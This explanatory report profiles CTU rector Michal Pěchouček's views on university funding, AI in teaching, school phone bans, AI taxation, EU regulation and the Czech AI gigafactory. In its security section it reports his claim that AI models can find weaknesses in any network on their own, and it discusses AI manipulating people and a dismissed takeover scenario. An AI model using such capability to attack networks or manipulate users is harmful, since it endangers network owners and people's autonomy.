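Some politicians think universities already get too much money. Miroslav Krejčí, an MP for the governing Motorists, considers them a black hole for money, according to *Milan Pospíšil* (2026), a Czech Radio interview with the chair of the rectors' conference. Pospíšil replied that universities could perhaps save money by merging fields of study, but would risk losing good teachers. Pěchouček accepts part of the criticism. Before the election, he wrote that higher pay for teachers should be funded mainly by more efficient teaching, and described how his faculty had merged duplicate courses and dropped unpopular ones.

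A rector who asks for money that his own university would receive has an obvious conflict of interest. Pěchouček's programme partly addresses this, since he wants CTU to depend less on public budgets and has promised to publish his pay. He also pledged to hold no other job and no paid executive post in a company, but the pledge does not cover investments. CTU's "own" budget also depends on the state, and he originally planned to finance the Starting Grant partly from the public money CTU receives for its long-term research development.

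In its 2030 strategy, the Czech government itself called public support for AI research insufficient, so the case for more funding doesn't depend on Pěchouček's word. The government's assessment supports spending more on Czech AI research, but not necessarily at CTU.

### What to teach when machines write the code

Pěchouček thinks universities must immediately change how they teach programming. In a Vogue interview that CTU (2026) republished in May, he said current teaching is no longer relevant because programmers now work with AI agents. He would still teach the foundations. In Czech Radio's *Matematika je pod brutálním útokem AI. Univerzita by měla rozumět budoucnosti* (2026), he said students need to know what an algorithm is, how complex it is and how much memory it needs, even though they no longer write the program by hand.

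This position is reasonable, since someone who can't judge an algorithm can't tell whether a machine has chosen a good one. But it is unclear how students will learn to judge algorithms if AI also does their exercises. Pěchouček recognises the problem. He expects AI to check some assignments that another AI has written, which he called "a bit dystopian".

He makes a similar argument for mathematics and physics. He told E15, in the interview republished by Czech Technical University in Prague, that people who master such basic disciplines need not fear technological change. But he also says that mathematics is under "brutal attack" from AI. Mathematics may well remain the best training for understanding and checking what AI produces, but that doesn't mean mathematicians' jobs are safe.

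He expects interest in computer science to fall, as he says it already has in the United States, and wants degrees that combine the subject with others, such as software engineering with biomedicine or architecture. His evidence on jobs is weak. He told AutoSAP that half of American software engineering graduates were unemployed, but gave no source, and on Czech Television he spoke only of unemployment among science and technology graduates. Combined degrees might protect graduates by teaching them a field in which to apply AI, but he has offered no data showing that they do.

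Pěchouček wants to get new degree programmes accredited during his term, and CTU can make smaller changes sooner. He promised to let students choose more courses from other faculties, to discuss minor specialisations shared between faculties and universities, and to have an internal council regularly check whether programmes are still relevant. He also thought the council had too few support staff and should handle applications electronically, so CTU can fix some of the delay itself.

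### Phones in schools

In spring 2026 Pěchouček signed a petition asking the government for a blanket restriction on smartphones in schools. He told E15 that phones make teachers less effective and take away uninterrupted time that children could spend creatively. In June the government submitted a bill to ban phones in schools from September 2027, including during breaks, with exceptions for health and teaching, according to Reuters' *Czech government plans to ban mobile phones in schools from 2027* (2026). The petition may not have prompted the bill, since other countries were introducing similar limits.

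The evidence supports his point about attention better than a general ban. IRTIS, a research team at Masaryk University in Brno, found that many students and teachers see phones as a distraction, and that in some experiments the mere presence of a phone worsened students' performance. Other studies found that phones did no harm or could help with learning. There was almost no research on Czech children. Czech schools have had broader powers to ban phones since 2020.

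The Czech Medical Association (ČLS JEP) has backed restricting phones in schools on health grounds. Its statement *Zákaz mobilů ve školách jako nástroj pro ochranu duševního zdraví dětí* (2026) links unlimited phone use to poorer sleep and more anxiety. These are correlations for phone use in general, so they do not show how much a ban during school hours would help children who can use their phones all evening.

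## What does he say about security, the risks of AI and Czechia's place in the world?

In 2019 the Czech government made security its national theme in AI. The choice suited Pěchouček's background in cybersecurity, but he has no documented part in it. His warnings, most of them from interviews in 2026, extend beyond security. He says that AI has made attacks on computer networks cheap, that people could lose the ability to make their own decisions, and that the state needs to discuss taxing AI.

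### The national theme of 2019

Babiš (2019), in *Prime Minister's speech at the Solair 2019 conference*, said the government's main priority was a European centre of excellence in "AI for Citizens' Safety and Security". The centre would build on what Czechia already did well. Babiš pointed to the country's traditions in industry, defence and security, and to Czech companies that had succeeded in protecting people from cyberattacks. He did not name Avast, the obvious example. Specialising also fitted the European Commission's plans for networks of centres with a specific focus.

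Industry minister Karel Havlíček wanted Czech projects to cover road traffic, crime and terrorism as well, according to CTK's *Czech Republic wants to host EU AI centre*. This weakened the argument, because a strong antivirus industry doesn't show that a country can lead in policing or road safety.

Havlíček expected the EU to choose four hosts in the first half of 2020, and named Germany, France and a Scandinavian country, probably Finland, as the other favourites. The Czech centre would have been a group of research and industrial centres, without a new building. He also said several billion euros would be available from the EU's Horizon research programme from 2021. The call that prompted the bid was far smaller, as the Commission planned to spend €50 million on the whole network in 2020, according to *Prague to become centre for artificial intelligence* (Andrews, 2019).

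In March 2020 CTU, Charles University and Masaryk University signed a memorandum to build the centre. CTU (2020) described three parts: an office to share information, mainly from the EU; a platform for research on the legal, ethical, economic and social effects of AI; and, as the central part, a fund for advanced research without a prescribed purpose. The fund was modelled on DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, and would have supplemented existing grants. The universities were reviving an idea that the government had weakened in the 2019 strategy.

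CTU's announcement does not mention Pěchouček. The rector at the time, Vojtěch Petráček, spoke for the university. Pěchouček co-founded prg.ai, which the announcement mentions only as an example of the Czech initiatives that the centre would connect with. There is no evidence that the DARPA idea came from him, although the US Defense Department had funded some of his research.

It is unclear how the bid ended, and there is no documented award to Prague. Andrews gave 13 November 2019 as the planned deadline for the Commission's call, almost four months before the universities signed their memorandum. If the Commission kept to that date, the memorandum came too late to be part of an application.

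Security remained a theme after the bid. In 2026 CTU's Faculty of Electrical Engineering, which houses Pěchouček's AI Center, became the guarantor for cybersecurity and public administration in the Czech AI Factory, a project built around a new supercomputer called KarolAI (FEE CTU).

### Cheap attacks, expensive defence

In an interview for E15's programme FLOW, which CTU (2026) summarised in May, Pěchouček said that cyberattacks are cheap while defence is becoming increasingly expensive. He considers well-planned attacks by undemocratic regimes such as North Korea a major danger. He also said that systems like Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, can already find weaknesses in any network by themselves.

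In the E15 magazine interview that the Czech Technical University in Prague republished in July, he said he had long warned of AI carrying out cyberattacks and that this was now happening. His claim about "any network" goes further. A model may find a weakness that an attacker can't use, and many networks have people watching who can stop an intruder.

It is less certain that defence must keep getting more expensive, because defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. But they still have to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker may need only one, so the asymmetry Pěchouček describes could persist even if both sides had equally good tools.

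His response to the risks of AI has shifted from the technical defence he worked on at Avast to education. His biggest goal, according to CTU, is to raise a generation that can resist the pitfalls of AI, and he considers both reading and mathematics essential for this.

Public education makes sense as a defence against fraud and disinformation, where an attacker has to deceive someone. It helps much less against a model that finds a flaw in a network. For that, Czechia still needs security engineers and money for defence. Education is also slow. Pěchouček says the next five years will decide the stability of Western society, and a child who starts school today will still be at primary school in five years.

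### Losing the ability to decide

Pěchouček told Goldbergerová (2026), in an interview for the magazine Hrot, that the biggest danger of AI is people gradually losing the ability to make decisions for themselves. He also worries that society can't adapt to such rapid change, but he is not afraid that AI will take over the world.

He has long dismissed the takeover scenario. In the E15 magazine interview, he recalled people asking him around 2010 whether AI could destroy humanity. He used to answer that humanity could do that by itself, and that bigger problems, such as new viruses, major wars and dangerous dictators, would come before advanced AI. He says all of these have since arrived. His argument is about which dangers come first, so it doesn't rule out AI becoming as dangerous later.

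His concern about autonomy overlaps with his concern about manipulation. He wants schools and universities to teach people to resist algorithms that try to influence them. He also thinks Czechia trains far too few psychologists, and that fewer people would use AI as a substitute for therapy if there were more. At universities the risk is superficial work, and Czech Radio described institutions such as CTU looking for ways to keep young scientists from losing their deep understanding because of AI tools.

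A loss of autonomy would be hard to measure, because someone who follows a chatbot's advice may still feel that the decision was their own. This also makes it hard to know what a government should do about it, and Pěchouček's suggestions are mostly about education.

In May he told TV Noe that the impact of research on AI ethics and safety is not keeping up with the speed of AI development (CTU). The Czech record fits this complaint, since the 2019 strategy failed most often in its chapter on law and ethics. The platform in the universities' 2020 memorandum would have covered this kind of research.

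Pěchouček doesn't expect anyone to stop AI. He told E15 that he could hardly find a weakness that would reverse the trend or slow it much, and that only outside shocks such as wars and epidemics might affect it. *prg.ai newsletter #61* (2026) reported that Pope Leo XIV used his first encyclical to appeal to governments to slow AI development. Pěchouček may be right that governments won't do so, but this is a prediction about politics, and his reasons are mostly about the technology.

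He also sees great benefits in AI, and called 2026 a turning point for research done with it. In an address to the Learned Society of the Czech Republic, he gave the example of AlphaFold2, a program that predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins in two years, far more than scientists had worked out in the previous 70 years.

### A tax on AI

Pěchouček expects AI to hit the middle class hardest, including programmers, lawyers and bank analysts. In the 2018 study, the risk was also highest in the middle, but not for highly qualified work. In the FLOW interview he said that the state would lose tax revenue, with fatal effects on public budgets, and that it was time for a debate on taxing AI. He warned that if the state acted too late, social harmony could break down and property could lose much of its value. E15 chose a stronger headline, which translates as "We won't avoid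 taxing artificial intelligence".

The state collects income tax and social insurance contributions on employees' wages. If a program takes over the work, the state loses that revenue unless it can collect as much from whoever profits. This is a particular problem for a country that buys most of its AI from abroad, because other countries may tax much of the profit.

The main economic objection to a tax on AI is that it would tax a tool of production. Automation would become more expensive, so companies would automate less, and productivity and eventually wages would grow more slowly. Economists who make this objection usually prefer to tax profits or incomes, regardless of the technology behind them. The objection is especially relevant in Czechia, where Kačena lists slow adoption of AI among the country's weaknesses. A Czech tax could also push companies to move work to countries without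 one. The tax would also be hard to define, because ordinary office software now contains AI.

Pěchouček's case for a new tax depends on how many jobs disappear, and he sounded less pessimistic about this in E15 magazine. He said AI would not push people out of work completely, because automating the last step without human supervision costs too much. He expects people who can work with AI to replace those who can't. If he is right, the state would keep much of its revenue from taxing wages, and the new tax would be less urgent.

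Pěchouček complained in May that politicians were ignoring the subject. By June the labour minister had announced a group to monitor AI's effects on employment and prepare scenarios, according to *prg.ai newsletter #61*. The group is a sensible start, because the government needs to know how much revenue is at risk before it can choose a tax.

### Does regulation hold Europe back?

Pěchouček told Hrot that AI is not a race with one winner. This is a useful correction for Czechia, which is too small to win such a race. A Czech hospital can benefit from a model built in California, and a research group in Prague can lead its field even if Czechia does not lead in AI overall. The claim is less convincing for the most powerful models, which only a few companies can afford to build. Some countries can also lose out even if no single country wins. Goldbergerová wrote that the United States and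 China were on a train that Europe was missing.

She added that excessive regulation is not the main reason, although people often blame it. She said this in her introduction to the interview and was not quoting Pěchouček. His plans for CTU suggest that his priorities would be better research, more people from abroad, private capital and more willingness to take risks. He remains optimistic, and Mareš quoted him in November as saying "Věřím Evropě" ("I believe in Europe").

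Pěchouček has no documented public position on the EU's AI Act. He doesn't see regulation as the main problem, but that doesn't mean he supports the Act.

Czech industry puts much more emphasis on the rules. The Confederation of Industry and several partner organisations made Jan Kavalírek, the former government commissioner, their joint AI ambassador in Brussels to argue for less bureaucracy. He said that Czechia had been the first to propose removing unnecessary bureaucracy from the AI Act, prg.ai reported in *Industry and Research in Central and Eastern Europe Speak with One Voice*. Milena Jabůrková, a vice-president of the Confederation, argued that Europe can't lead in technology if it makes rules without the people who take the risks. Kačena, speaking for the Czech National AI Platform, was milder and asked for rules made in dialogue with those who develop and use AI.

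Kavalírek also wants more investment in research and development, so the disagreement is partly about what to do first.

Some criticism also comes from outside industry. Radim Polčák, a vice-rector of Masaryk University who supported the 2020 memorandum, said in e15's *Na nástup umělé inteligence nejsme připraveni, říká prorektor Masarykovy univerzity Polčák* that the AI Act took effect too early and that the EU was already amending it. He expects large technology companies to adapt. The Czech Telecommunication Office, the proposed main supervisor, is trying to reassure companies with its leaflet *AI Act v ČR*, in which it acknowledges a strong aversion to new regulation and promises a minimal Czech law with no extra national rules.

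### Brussels and the gigafactory

In spring 2026 Pěchouček attended a meeting in Prague with Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for digital policy. Kavalírek hosted it, and Kačena and prg.ai's director, Lenka Kučerová, also took part. *prg.ai newsletter #61* describes a discussion of Czech successes and sums up the message as "Brussels must count on us", but does not report anything Pěchouček said. His presence shows that the organisers consider him a leading figure in Czech AI, but not that he influenced the Commission.

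The largest Czech request to Brussels is for an AI gigafactory, which is easy to confuse with several other projects.

| Project | Purpose | Location | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Centre of Excellence | Research on AI and security | Prague, with partners elsewhere | No documented award |
| National Center for Artificial Intelligence | Joint research by universities and companies | Coordinated by CTU | Running since April 2026 |
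| Czech AI Factory | A supercomputer and advice for its users | Ostrava, with hubs in Prague and Brno | Launched in May 2026 |
| AI gigafactory | A much larger data centre for developing and running AI | Prague-Zbraslav | Application in preparation |

The cabinet backed the gigafactory bid on 22 June. According to Týden.cz's *Vláda schválila projekt podpory vybudování AI Gigafactory v Česku* (2026), the project would cost about CZK 100 billion. České Radiokomunikace, a private telecommunications company, would invest 70 billion, own the site and carry the financial risk, while the Czech state and the Commission would each provide 15 billion. In the first phase the state promises to buy computing capacity for CZK 2.5 billion between 2028 and 2032, and the EU would match this sum.

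Kačena argues that researchers, start-ups and public bodies can't get enough computing power. Havlíček stresses security and independence in areas such as health care and the army. That independence would be only partial, because the site's servers, though assembled at a factory in Pardubice, would use chips from the American company Nvidia. Havlíček also says the project will not cost the budget anything extra, because the state would redirect money it already spends on cloud services. That depends on ministries moving their work to the site.

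The EU opened the competition in July, for up to seven sites. It offers up to €10 billion from European and national budgets and hopes to attract at least €20 billion in private money (Týden.cz). Sedlák points out in *Sliby vs. realita* that the Commission had originally planned to invest €20 billion itself. The Commission has also moved the deadline for applications from 12 November to 3 December, and then to 4 February 2027, so the result that Czech ministers expected by the end of 2026 will come later.

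Kavalírek, who now coordinates the bid for České Radiokomunikace, told Sedlák that another unexpected delay did not look very professional. He has an interest in a quick decision, but the delays are real. They also complicate the argument about regulation, because they result from the Commission's slow procedure for awarding money, which a lighter AI Act would not speed up.

Pěchouček has no documented public view on the gigafactory. He believes that competitive AI grows around leading research, so he would probably see computing power as useful but not sufficient. CTU would benefit because universities are among the intended users, so any endorsement of the bid from him would come from an interested party.
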